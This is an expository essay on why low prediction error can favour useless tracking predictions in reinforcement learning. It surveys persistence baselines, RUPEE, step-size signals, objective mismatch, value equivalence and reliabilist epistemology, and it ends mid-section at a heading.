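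Frequent changes also leave the agent little time to compare predictors. In the earlier example, detecting a lead of 0.01 in the Brier score took about 384 independent questions, but the robot leaves each room after 100 steps. It has to combine scores from several visits, and the combined average can hide that one predictor is better near walls and the other in the open.

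## Can a prediction that anticipates nothing score better than one that does?

A tracking prediction, which repeats the signal's latest value, can have a lower error than an anticipatory prediction that is flawed in some way. This can happen even when the agent can compute every return exactly. But a tracking prediction can only change after the signal has, while an anticipatory one changes first, which is usually the reason for having a prediction.

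### A signal that switches on and off

Suppose a robot's touch sensor reads 1 for 20 steps, then 0 for 20 steps, and keeps repeating this cycle. The robot predicts the return with a discount of 0.3. While the sensor stays at 1, the return is 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43, so multiply it by 0.7 to put it on the same scale as the signal. One prediction tracks the sensor. The other has exactly the right shape but is 0.25 too high throughout. Just before contact, they look like this:

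| Steps until contact | Scaled return | Tracking | Anticipatory, 0.25 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.25 |

The tracking prediction is wrong only near the two edges of the pulse. Its squared errors before contact add up to

$$1 + 0.3^2 + 0.09^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.09} \approx 1.10$$

and the same errors occur before contact ends, for a total of about 2.20 per cycle. The anticipatory prediction has a squared error of 0.25² = 0.0625 on each of the 40 steps, for a total of 2.50. The tracking prediction wins.

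Suppose the robot brakes whenever its prediction is above 0.5. It brakes two steps before contact if it uses the anticipatory prediction, but only after it has hit the wall if it uses the tracking prediction.

The tracker's error grows with the number of times the signal changes, while the anticipatory prediction's error grows with the time that passes. With 10 steps on and 10 off, the tracker's total error would still be about 2.20, but the anticipatory prediction's would fall to 1.25. The tracker scores better only if a full cycle lasts more than about 35 steps. Many signals that matter to a robot, such as contact with a wall, stay the same for much longer than that.

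The scores also depend on the error measure. Under absolute error, the tracker's total is 2.86 and the anticipatory prediction's is 10, because absolute error gives more weight to small errors that persist.

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, drew two hypothetical predictions of a square pulse like this one, also with a discount of 0.3, and the tracker again had the lower error. Their tracker repeats the value from the previous step, whereas in their 2023 article it repeats the last value observed. The difference matters because one more step of delay in the example above would add 1 to the tracker's squared error at each edge. Its total would rise to 4.20, which is higher than the error of the prediction that anticipates the pulse.

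### A robot arm's elbow

A drawing can show that something is possible without showing that it happens with real data. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) uses recordings of a person controlling a robotic arm to handle objects. Two learners predicted the angle of the elbow motor with a discount of 0.99, which means looking about 2.5 seconds ahead. They used the same temporal-difference algorithm and settings, and differed only in their features.

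One prediction rose and fell before the elbow angle did, while the other only followed the angle. Yet the one that followed had the lower return error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. Engineers use predictions like these to help control bionic limbs, but a prediction that repeats what the angle sensor already measures is of little use to a controller. Kearney and Pilarski also ask whether such a prediction counts as knowledge.

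The comparison has some weaknesses. It covers only one signal, and Kearney and Pilarski don't describe the two sets of features or give a number for the gap. They also plot absolute error, which favoured the tracker much more than squared error did in the pulse example.

### Touch predictions in Minecraft

Kearney and colleagues then tested what happens when an agent builds further predictions on a tracker. They used a simplified version of Ring's construction of spatial knowledge from touch. Their agent moved around a 30-by-30-block pen in Minecraft. Each wall had a base of a different colour and a silver column in the middle. At every step, the agent received a camera image and a signal showing whether it was touching something.

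Two learners predicted whether the agent would feel a wall if it reached out. The first applied tile coding to the touch signal and 100 randomly chosen pixels. Tile coding lays several overlapping grids over the range of possible inputs and turns on one feature in each grid, for the cell that contains the current input. The second learner had a single feature that was always 1. With only one weight to adjust, it had to make the same prediction everywhere and could change that prediction only by learning from what it had just felt, so its prediction tracked touch.

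Kearney and colleagues compared the learners over 30 trials of 250,000 steps using RUPEE, a running estimate of how much a prediction can still improve given its features. The constant-feature learner accumulated less RUPEE than the tile-coding one, so anyone choosing by RUPEE would have kept the constant-feature learner.

Each agent then got two more predictions, touch-left and touch-right, which predict what the touch prediction would be if the agent turned left or right. All of these had good features, including the sampled pixels, so they differed mainly in the touch prediction they were learning to match.

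Kearney and colleagues averaged the predictions over 150 occasions on which an agent walked up to a wall and turned left, which leaves the wall on its right. The tile-coded touch prediction rose as the agent approached and fell as it turned away. The touch-right prediction built on it rose as the wall came round to the agent's right, roughly as it should. In the other agent, touch-right rose before the turn, when there was no wall on the right. Touch-left was worse, because it predicted a wall on the left while the turn was bringing the wall to the agent's right.

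This happens because the tracker's value depends on whether the agent has touched something recently, not on which way it is facing. After the agent feels a wall, its touch prediction stays high whichever way it turns next. Kearney (2023), whose doctoral thesis *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel* includes the same experiment, explains that this makes touch-left and touch-right impossible to tell apart.

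The predictions built on the tracker had only slightly higher RUPEE than the others, so RUPEE barely revealed the failure. This makes sense because RUPEE compares touch-left with the touch prediction it is supposed to match, not with the actual walls. If the touch prediction is wrong, touch-left can match it well and still be wrong about the walls.

### How much the examples prove

These examples show only that error can rank *imperfect* predictions in an unhelpful order. A perfect prediction of the pulse has zero return error, much lower than the tracker's, so zero error can still be the ideal.

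The shifted prediction also wouldn't last long in a real learner. If the learner's features include a constant, training on squared error would remove the uniform error of 0.25 by changing one weight. But an agent with thousands of predictions may have to decide which to keep before it has finished learning them, or its features may be too coarse for any of them to become accurate. In both cases the problem remains, because the agent has to compare imperfect predictions.

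Errors in timing are harder to remove by training. A prediction of the pulse that has the right shape but comes two steps early has a total squared error of 2.80, so it also scores worse than the tracker, even though it would make the robot brake in time. Weather forecasters call a version of this problem the double penalty. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains that squared error penalises a misplaced storm twice, once for missing the real storm and again for predicting one where there was none, but penalises a forecast with no storm only once.

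*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a formula for this. If a forecast has a wave of the right size, A, but displaces it by an angle φ, where 360° is a full wavelength, its mean squared error is

$$A^2(1-\cos\varphi)$$

A forecast that leaves the wave out has a mean squared error of A²/2. A forecast that misplaces the wave by more than 60°, or a sixth of a wavelength, therefore scores worse than one with no wave.

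AI weather models trained to minimize squared error blur small features that they can't place exactly. *WeatherMesh-3* (2025), which describes one such model, says that a blurry forecast is often less useful than a sharper one with a slightly higher error. A forecaster who doesn't know where a storm will be should give a middling value for the *average* rainfall at each place, so the blurring is honest. But it shows that low error and usefulness can conflict even in systems that people rely on.

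The Minecraft experiment doesn't establish whether the tracker was also the more accurate of the two, because RUPEE doesn't measure accuracy, as Kearney and colleagues say. They knew where the walls were and plotted the predictions against the truth, but they reported no error figures for that comparison.

A prediction that anticipates nothing can score better than one that does. If an agent can face four ways on each of 900 squares, it has 3,600 possible positions, and it is right next to a wall and facing it in only 120 of them. If it spent equal time in all 3,600, a prediction of "no contact" everywhere would have a mean squared error of 0.033. A prediction that was off by 0.2 everywhere would have a higher mean squared error, 0.04, even if it clearly distinguished walls from open space.

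The experiment confirms that RUPEE is unreliable for comparing predictors with different features, and an off-policy agent may have few other ways to compare them.

A further objection is that the tracker was set up to fail. Kearney and colleagues chose the constant feature because it clearly couldn't represent where the walls were, and no engineer would seriously consider it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often RUPEE would mislead someone choosing between two reasonable candidates. The robot arm may be closer to practice, but it's hard to tell without a description of its features. But while an engineer can reject the constant feature by looking at it, an agent that invents its own features needs an automatic test. RUPEE can't be that test on its own, because it rated the obviously useless candidate as better.

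Finally, no agent in these experiments acted on its predictions. Kearney and colleagues often write about decision-making, but they measured how one prediction affected other predictions. An agent with a false touch-left prediction would probably also navigate badly, but they didn't test this.

### Measuring against persistence

Meteorologists have long had a name for the tracker. They call it a persistence forecast, because it assumes that current conditions will persist. The Glossary of Meteorology's *persistence forecast* entry says that it often serves as a standard of comparison, especially for very short forecasts. The comparison usually takes the form of a skill score:

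$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the reference forecast}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that is no better than the reference has a skill of 0. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research explains that this separates the forecaster's contribution from the ease of the problem, since a low error may only mean that the weather was easy to predict. For the touch signal, the scores are:

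| Prediction | Total squared error | Skill against the long-run average | Skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 9.34 | 0 | −3.25 |
| Tracking | 2.20 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Anticipatory, 0.25 too high | 2.50 | 0.73 | −0.14 |
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The tracker looks skilful when scored against the long-run average of 0.5, but scoring it against persistence correctly shows that it has no skill. *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill* (Mittermaier, 2007) similarly found that persistence is harder to beat than a random forecast.

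But this only partly solves the problem. The anticipatory prediction has negative skill, so an engineer who discarded every prediction that failed to beat persistence would discard the one that could prevent a collision. A different reference wouldn't help, because dividing both errors by the same number can't change which is larger.

The order does change if the engineer corrects each prediction before comparing them. Subtracting 0.25 makes the anticipatory prediction perfect. The best correction for the tracker replaces its 0s with 0.07 and its 1s with 0.93, which only reduces its total from 2.20 to 1.99. The corrected tracker is a mixture of persistence and the long-run average. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* points out that such a mixture is more accurate than either method alone. It recommends using the most accurate simple method as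 the reference, and says that forecasters have mostly ignored this.

Researchers still sometimes leave out the persistence baseline. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) criticises studies that compare several models of a stock index with each other but not with a forecast that repeats the previous day's close. Without that comparison, a low error doesn't show that a model has learned anything. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), which tests forecasts of wildfire smoke, treats persistence as the "skill floor" that a model has to beat. Persistence is hard to beat over the next few hours because smoke levels change slowly.

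Even a good predictor can fail to beat persistence, though. If nothing available to the agent gives any warning of a change, the best prediction may be close to the latest value. This is roughly true of a stock index from one day to the next.

Persistence can also mean repeating the last full cycle instead of the last value. *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for models that forecast industrial data, uses this seasonal version and scales errors so that it scores 1. Repeating the last value scores 1.22, which is worse. On the touch signal, repeating the last 40 steps would predict every contact perfectly. A very simple method can therefore anticipate, as long as someone supplies the cycle length.

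### Counting the moments of change

The tracker scores better because it is right during the long stretches when the signal doesn't change. An obvious response is to give more weight to errors around the times when it does. The table below shows the results of this weighting for the touch signal. It also includes a third prediction, which is made as if the signal were always about to switch, so it is 1 when the sensor reads 0 and 0 when the sensor reads 1.

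| Prediction | All 40 steps | Five steps before each change | One step before each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| Anticipatory, 0.25 too high | 2.50 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Always expects a switch | 36.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

Counting only the five steps before each change works well here, because the anticipatory prediction's total falls to 0.63 while the tracker's stays at 2.20. But narrowing the window to a single step brings back the forecaster's dilemma, because the prediction that always expects a switch gets a perfect score even though it is by far the worst over the whole cycle.

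Weighting thresholds solves the problem for probability forecasts, but Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt existing methods for single-number forecasts, such as a predicted return. They say it is safe, though, to group cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. For the touch signal, this grouping shows the difference between the two predictions, since the scaled return is always 0.30 when the anticipatory prediction is 0.55 but can be anything from 0 to 1 when the tracker is at 0.

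Another safe option is to choose the weights from what the agent knows when it makes the prediction. The expected return still has the lowest expected squared error in each situation, however much that situation counts. In the Minecraft pen, for example, an engineer could count only predictions made within two blocks of a wall, whether or not the agent went on to touch it. The engineer can do this because they have a map. An agent without one would have to recognise from its own features that a wall was near, which the agent with a single constant feature couldn't do.

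## What can be measured besides error?

RUPEE, the running error estimate in Kearney, Koop and Pilarski's Minecraft experiment, favoured a touch prediction that anticipated nothing. An agent that can't rely on error needs another way to judge its predictions. Researchers have tried looking inside the learning algorithm, measuring how well an agent acts on its predictions, and choosing which predictions to learn based on the agent's main task.

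### Step sizes as a clue

The learners described so far use one step size for all their features. In 1992, Sutton published Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta, or IDBD, which gives each feature its own step size and adjusts it during learning. Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019). The step size should grow when several corrections in a row push a weight the same way, because a single larger correction would have been quicker. It should shrink when the corrections keep reversing, because the weight is overshooting.

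For feature i, the update is

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i, \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow e^{\beta_i}$$

where α<sub>i</sub> is the step size, x<sub>i</sub> is the feature's value, δ is the prediction error and h<sub>i</sub> is a fading record of recent changes to that feature's weight. The constant θ sets how fast step sizes change. Suppose θ is 0.1, the feature's value is 1 and h<sub>i</sub> is 0.2. A new error of 0.5 agrees with the recent changes, so the step size grows by about 1 per cent. An error of −0.5 would shrink it by about 1 per cent.

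Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues adapted IDBD to temporal-difference learning and called the result TIDBD. They tested a more stable version by predicting the position of a robotic arm's gripper in 24 recordings of people using the arm to move balls. They replaced a random quarter of the features with noise. The step sizes of the noisy features kept shrinking until they were all smaller than the step size of any ordinary feature.

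They suggested that step sizes might also show early on whether a prediction is worth keeping. If many of its features have large step sizes, the features suit the prediction. A system like Horde, with thousands of predictions and limited computing power, could then drop the unpromising ones before it finished learning them.

### Back to Minecraft

In a 2023 article, Kearney and colleagues extended the method to off-policy predictions and repeated the Minecraft experiment. One agent again predicted touch from tile-coded pixels, while the other used a single feature that was always 1, so its prediction was a tracker.

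The step sizes of the touch-left and touch-right predictions differed clearly between the two agents, while their RUPEE values had barely differed. In the agent with the tracker, the average step size stayed at about 0.25 throughout. In the other agent, it fell as the predictions improved. This makes sense, because the predictions built on the tracker had a target that couldn't be predicted from their features.

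But step sizes didn't separate the two touch predictions themselves, which ended up with similar values late in learning. To tell them apart, Kearney and colleagues divided the size of each weight by its step size:

$$\frac{|w_i|}{\alpha_i}$$

This ratio is high for a feature that has a large weight and no longer needs much correction. It was higher for the tile-coded touch prediction than for the tracker, and also higher for the predictions built on the tile-coded prediction.

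The 2019 suggestion was that large step sizes are a good sign, whereas here small ones are, but both can be right at different times. The step size of a relevant feature may grow while its weight moves steadily towards the right value, then shrink once the weight gets there. A small step size can mean either that the feature is useless or that the agent has finished learning about it, and checking the weight helps to tell which.

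However, the ratio depends on the units of the features. If an engineer multiplies a feature by 10, the agent can make the same predictions with a weight a tenth as large and learn at the same speed with a step size a hundredth as large. The ratio then rises tenfold, although the prediction has not changed. The ratio can also rise for a useless feature if its step size shrinks towards zero while its weight stays at a small nonzero value.

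The tracker's low ratio may also have depended on the choice of signal. Its only feature is always 1, so its weight is its prediction. If the agent rarely touches a wall, that weight is usually close to 0. If the signal were instead 1 for open space and 0 for contact, every error would change sign and the step size would develop in the same way, but the weight would usually be close to 1. A prediction of 0.03 would become 0.97, making the ratio about 32 times as large for an equally useless prediction.

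The ratio would also miss some trackers. Suppose a learner predicts the next touch reading using only the current one as a feature. If contact usually lasts a long time, the weight will settle close to 1 and the step size can become small. The ratio will be high, even though the prediction just repeats the sensor reading.

The experiment therefore shows that the learning process contains information that RUPEE doesn't capture, at least in one simple world with one deliberately poor alternative. It doesn't show that relevant features make a prediction useful. A robot can have excellent features for predicting its battery's temperature and never need that prediction.

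### Predicting its own confidence

An agent could also learn how much to trust each prediction in different situations. *Introspective Agents* (Sherstan, White and colleagues, 2016) proposes doing this with additional general value functions, whose cumulants come from the agent's own learning instead of its sensors.

One of these predictions measures familiarity. Its cumulant is always 1 and its starting value is 0, so it rises only in states the agent has visited. With a discount of 0 and a step size of 0.1, it reaches 0.1 after one visit and 0.88 after twenty. Another uses the squared temporal-difference error as its cumulant, so it estimates how large the original prediction's errors will be. A third estimates variance.

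Sherstan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a three-by-three grid that predicts the colour of the wall in each direction. The robot mostly moves up and left. The upper wall keeps changing colour, while the left wall hardly changes. In the top left corner, the robot has plenty of experience of both walls, but its expected error is high only for the upper one, so it can trust its prediction about the left wall. It shouldn't trust any of its predictions in parts of the grid it has rarely visited.

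Using several measures helps because each is ambiguous alone. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, a later article on such agents, points out that the familiarity measure can distinguish a prediction the agent has just added from a poor one, which certainty alone can't do.

Sherstan and colleagues proposed and illustrated this idea but didn't test whether agents made better decisions with it. Temporal-difference errors can also be small even when the predictions are far too high everywhere, and an agent that based its confidence on them would then be much too confident.

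### Measuring the loss a prediction saves

A more direct approach is to measure how much an agent reduces its expected loss by acting on a prediction, much as Xu defines the value of prediction. Xu proves that this value is never negative, but the proof assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities. An agent that acts on a false prediction can easily make worse decisions.

Suppose a robot passes through many doorways. The light in the next room is on half the time, and there is independently a 10 per cent chance of an obstacle behind the door. The robot can predict either from what it senses, but its model is too small to learn both. Model A predicts the light perfectly and always gives a 10 per cent chance of an obstacle. Model B predicts obstacles perfectly and always gives a 50 per cent chance that the light is on.

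Going through a doorway slowly is always safe but carries a penalty of 1. Going through at full speed carries a penalty of 20 if there is an obstacle and none otherwise. With model A, the robot's expected penalty at full speed is 2, so it always goes slowly. With model B, it slows down only when there is an obstacle.

| Model | Brier score for the light | Brier score for the obstacle | Total | Average cost per doorway |
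|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: foresees the light | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| B: foresees obstacles | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Model A is more accurate overall and has the better logarithmic score, 0.33 against model B's 0.69. But a robot using model A goes slowly every time, as would a robot given only the two long-run frequencies. Compared with using those frequencies alone, model A saves nothing and model B saves 0.9 per doorway.

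*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found the same conflict in standard test problems. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the result of each action and uses those predictions to plan. Training improves the logarithmic score of the model's next-step predictions, but the agent's goal is to collect reward. Lambert and colleagues call the gap between these aims "objective mismatch".

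One study trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal called the half-cheetah. On data from expert runs, models with better scores tended to earn more reward, but this did not hold on data that covered more of the possible situations. In the cart problem, the reward and the score on held-out data also peaked at very different points in training.

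In another test, they began with a cart model that earned a reward of 176. They then searched for small changes to its last layer, which holds about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would reduce the reward without worsening the score. The reward fell to 98 while the score improved slightly. Because they were looking for a bad model, the test is only weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces one, but it does prove that a bad model can score well on the data.

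Lambert and colleagues also tried giving more weight to errors close to the best route through the problem. This helped the cart agent learn from less data, but they needed to know the best route in advance. Training only on points very close to that route made performance worse, because the model failed when the cart strayed from it.

The evidence is mixed. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a review, calls the relationship between accuracy and performance "highly nuanced". It notes that learning from single steps is optimal in Bayesian theory, because single steps provide all the information an agent needs to learn the model and choose actions. In the doorway example, a robot with a large enough model would learn about both the light and the obstacles, so the conflict would disappear.

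### Being right only about what matters

For the doorway decision, model B is as good as a perfect model, since the light doesn't affect any of the costs. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this observation into a definition. An agent that plans repeatedly computes

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R + \gamma\,v(S') \mid S = s\big]$$

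which is the expected reward R for the next step under policy π plus the discounted value v of the situation S′ that follows. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same answer for every combination of the two. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions can't tell the models apart, so it may as well use the simpler one.

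Grimm and colleagues prove that ordinary training can fail to find such a model even when the agent can represent it. For example, the doorway robot could represent model B, which is exactly right for its decision, but training on the logarithmic score would select model A.

In their experiments, agents collected data by acting at random, learned a model from it, planned with the model and then acted in the real environment. The tasks included moving between four rooms, a simple game of catch and balancing the pole. Agents performed better with models trained for value equivalence than with models trained on the logarithmic score, especially when the models were small. In some tests, Grimm and colleagues supplied the true value functions of random policies, which an agent would not normally know, but the method also worked with functions that an agent could generate itself.

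They argue that the same principle explains the success of several earlier systems, including MuZero, which plans without being told the rules of its environment. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MuZero's model learns to predict the rewards, values and improved policies that the planner needs, rather than to reproduce its observations perfectly.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the family of training losses that includes MuZero's, as researchers normally use them, doesn't always recover the correct model and value function. These losses can fail, for example, when outcomes are random. Suppose the next situation is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. A correct model that also draws 0 or 1 at random will disagree with the real outcome half the time, for an average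 squared error of 0.5. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an average squared error of only 0.25, so training favors it even though the next situation is never worth 0.5.

That second model, which always predicts 0.5, gets the average right, and Voelcker and colleagues likewise found that a model without randomness can be enough to predict values accurately. But it can still mislead an agent that will be able to react to what happens. If the agent can swap the outcome for a guaranteed 0.6 after seeing it, it will keep a 1 and swap a 0, for an average of 0.8. An agent relying on the second model would expect to swap every time and get only 0.6. Voelcker and colleagues propose corrected losses and conclude that learning a calibrated model with randomness is still an advantage.

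### Letting the task choose the predictions

An agent that learns general value functions also has to decide what to predict. It can choose from infinitely many combinations of cumulant, policy and discount. One approach, called generate-and-test, is to propose predictions at random, keep the useful ones and replace the rest.

*General Value Function Networks* (2018) describes a simple version in which the main task uses the predictions as inputs. The agent periodically removes the predictions with the smallest weights in that task. *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test* (2022) applies the idea to auxiliary tasks, which are predictions that an agent learns only to improve its features. The agent works out which features each prediction shaped, then keeps the predictions that seem to have helped.

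Giving each prediction the right credit is hard. Suppose two predictions both warn the robot about obstacles. Each may get half the weight in the main task that it would get alone, so both may look weak enough to remove. Removing either one would do no harm, but if both were removed, the doorway robot would lose 0.9 per doorway.

Kearney, Koop and colleagues (2022) object in *What Should I Know?* that generate-and-test judges predictions without considering their use. The criticism applies to versions that replace predictions according to how well the agent is learning them, but not to the version that removes those with small weights in the main task. A random search also has far too many predictions to try.

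Meta-gradient methods adjust the question. The agent works out how a small change to the question, such as a different cumulant, would have affected its learning of the main task, and makes changes that would have helped. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) used two neural networks. One proposed cumulants and, in some tests, discounts. The other learned the predictions and the main task together, so that both shaped the same features. After several rounds of learning, the agent traced the main task's loss back through those rounds to adjust the network that proposed the questions. Looking only one round ahead, as earlier methods did, didn't work well enough because a better question takes time to improve the features.

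In one demanding test, only the predictions shaped the features, and the main task used those features without changing them. The discovered questions produced features that were good enough for the main task and better than those from popular questions designed by people. The discovered questions also helped an agent learn Atari video games from less data. Each result was the average of only three runs.

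Kearney, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making*, wanted an agent to find predictions that it could use as inputs when making decisions. Veeriah and colleagues' agents didn't use their predictions this way. Kearney, Günther and colleagues invented Monsoon World, in which two steps of monsoon alternate with two steps of drought. The agent earns 1 for watering its crops in a drought or leaving them alone in a monsoon, and 0 otherwise. It sees whether the crops grew, but not which season it is.

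One useful prediction is how soon watering would make the crops grow. If the discount is 0.9 until the crops grow and 0 once they do, the prediction's value is 1 during a drought, 0.81 at the first step of a monsoon and 0.9 at the second. An agent that knew this value would water whenever it was 1.

An agent with only its observations did no better than tossing a coin. One with two predictions chosen by experts acted almost optimally, and one that discovered its own two predictions did about as well. In the 2022 paper, Kearney and colleagues reported that 29 of 30 runs succeeded. In the remaining run, the agent settled on an unusual pair of questions and earned 0.5 per step, so the choice of predictions mattered. Even in the successful runs, the agent's predictions differed from the experts' and included one about a policy of choosing one action 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per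 cent.

Monsoon World is tiny, and the agent could have solved it without predictions. The season is always the opposite of what it was two steps earlier, so remembering the last two actions and their results would be enough. Kearney and colleagues also warn that the method is sensitive to the step sizes used to adjust the questions.

Another difficulty with the feedback is that the method changes the questions to reduce the main task's squared temporal-difference error, not to increase its reward. An agent that reliably earned nothing could have an error of zero. In Monsoon World, the two aims are close enough for the method to work, but they may not be elsewhere. The agent still chooses its predictions by an error, though it is now the error of the learner that uses them.

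### Useful for which task?

The strongest reason to keep measuring accuracy is that tasks change. Suppose the doorway robot gets a new job that requires light but involves no obstacles. It loses 1 point per room for using its headlamp and 4 points for crossing a dark room without it. With model B, the robot expects to lose 2 points per room if it leaves the lamp off, so it always uses the lamp and loses 1. With model A, it uses the lamp only in dark rooms and loses 0.5 points per room on average. An engineer who had discarded model A as useless would no longer have the better model for the new job.

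*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes a similar point about objective mismatch. It describes the mismatch as often acceptable when an agent has a single task, because a model that fits only the agent's usual experience may be enough. Addressing the mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes.

Usefulness is also slower to measure than error. A robot can often check a prediction within a few steps, but the benefit of acting on it may come much later and depend on many other decisions. A prediction that never bears on the robot's decisions gets no feedback of this kind.

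Part of the answer, in Grimm and colleagues' theory, is that a model useful for enough purposes has to be accurate. Suppose there are 100 situations and four actions, and the agent already knows the rewards. A complete description of what each action leads to then has 39,600 free numbers. If the model has to be right about all the actions for 50 sufficiently different value functions, at most 20,000 remain free. With 100 such functions, none remain free, and only the true model is left. The need to be useful across many varied tasks would therefore be enough to push an agent towards an accurate model.

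But few agents have enough capacity to get that far. The doorway robot had room for only one of its two models, and choosing by accuracy meant keeping the one that didn't help. Accuracy also favors some tasks over others, because the total error depends on which signals the engineer includes and where the robot spends its time. If the engineer had counted errors about obstacles three times as heavily as errors about the light, model A's total would have been 0.27, which is higher than model B's.

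In a 2023 thesis, Kearney argues for choosing predictions by their usefulness in decisions, but proposes a heuristic for judging them that combines accuracy with the usefulness of their features. An agent that expects new tasks has a good reason to keep some accurate predictions that it doesn't yet need. None of these predictions reduce its losses now, so to choose among them it needs some idea of what it may have to do later.

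## When is an accurate prediction knowledge?

On the classical philosophical analysis, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification requirement is meant to rule out luck. Someone who correctly guesses the way to a café, for example, doesn't know the way.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief can still be true by luck. In one of his cases, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself and, without realising it, has ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is justified and true, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

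Many philosophers then turned to how a belief comes about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Well over half of the beliefs such a process produces must be true, but not necessarily all. Perception and memory usually qualify, while guesswork and wishful thinking don't. This view, called reliabilism, suits machines because it doesn't require them to give reasons.

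A case Goldman published in 1976 shows why it is hard to say what counts as reliable. Henry is driving through the country, sees a barn and believes it is one. Unknown to him, the district is full of barn façades with nothing behind them, and he happens to be looking at the only real barn. His eyesight is good and his belief is true, but he would have believed the same thing in front of a façade. Goldman concluded that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn.

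The robot with the finger could be in the same position. Suppose it stops in front of the only real wall in a showroom full of curtains printed to look like brick. It predicts contact with probability 0.9, extends its finger and touches the wall. Its Brier score is an excellent 0.01, but it would have made the same prediction in front of a curtain.

### Accuracy as truth, reliability as justification

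Kearney and Pilarski apply this analysis to general value functions. They use accuracy in place of truth, so a prediction is true to the extent that it matches the return. They then ask whether reliability, meaning accuracy over many predictions, is enough for justification. They leave belief aside but note that it isn't trivial. People with blindsight can answer some questions about what is in front of them better than chance, yet don't believe their answers are accurate.

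Kearney and Pilarski conclude that reliability isn't enough to make a prediction knowledge. A single accurate prediction is very little evidence of reliability, since even a learner that outputs random numbers will sometimes match the return. A prediction's accuracy has to be measured over many situations, and an agent in the real world can't visit all of them. Kearney and Pilarski also think there is a deeper problem. The prediction has a clear accuracy over any given set of situations, but there is "nothing in the world which privileges one set of states over others".

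Suppose the robot predicts contact whenever it sees brick. This prediction is right 5% of the time in the showroom and 99% of the time across the whole city, so its reliability depends on whether we measure it in the showroom or across the city.

Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raise a similar difficulty about the process that produces a belief. The process behind the robot's prediction can be correctly described as using a camera, looking at brick, or looking at brick in a showroom. These kinds of process have different success rates, so a reliabilist has to say which one matters.

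### The situations an agent is likely to meet

A natural reply is to weight each situation by how likely the agent is to meet it. If the robot will work in ordinary offices, its wall prediction is reliable even though it would fail in the showroom. The robot's job determines which situations matter, even if nothing else about the world does. Weighting situations this way also answers the practical worry, because a good sample of the robot's experience can replace a test in every possible situation.

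However, the situations a robot meets depend on its behaviour, so a change of route can reverse the ranking of two predictors. The reply also favours trackers. On the earlier touch signal, which switches every 20 steps, a robot that always predicts no change is right 95 per cent of the time, so a reliabilist would call its predictions justified. The same problem arose in Kearney and Pilarski's robot-arm recordings.

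A reliabilist could accept this result. Perhaps a robot in the middle of an empty hall knows that it won't touch anything on the next step, and the prediction is just not very useful. When the tracker fails to predict a wall, its prediction is false, so it isn't knowledge anyway.

But this defence overlooks that the tracker would still have predicted no contact if there had been a wall just ahead. Robert Nozick argued that a person knows something only if they wouldn't have believed it had it been false, a condition called sensitivity. The tracker's prediction of no contact fails this condition however often it is right. A prediction based on the camera can pass in an ordinary office, though it fails in the showroom. An engineer can test for sensitivity by putting a board in front of the robot and checking whether the prediction rises before the finger touches the board.

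An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local reliability, which concerns cases close to the one in question, from global reliability, which concerns all or many uses of a method. Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge requires both. The tracker is globally reliable but predicts poorly near contact. The distinction helps, but someone still has to decide which cases are close.

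Another objection is that an agent could be reliable without having any reason to think so. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought that Norman's belief wasn't justified. If BonJour is right, a robot needs some evidence of its own reliability, such as a record of its past errors. Sutton's principle that an AI should be able to verify its own knowledge is much the same requirement. Kearney and Pilarski suggest that signals from inside the learning process could provide further support.

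### If accuracy is the only goal

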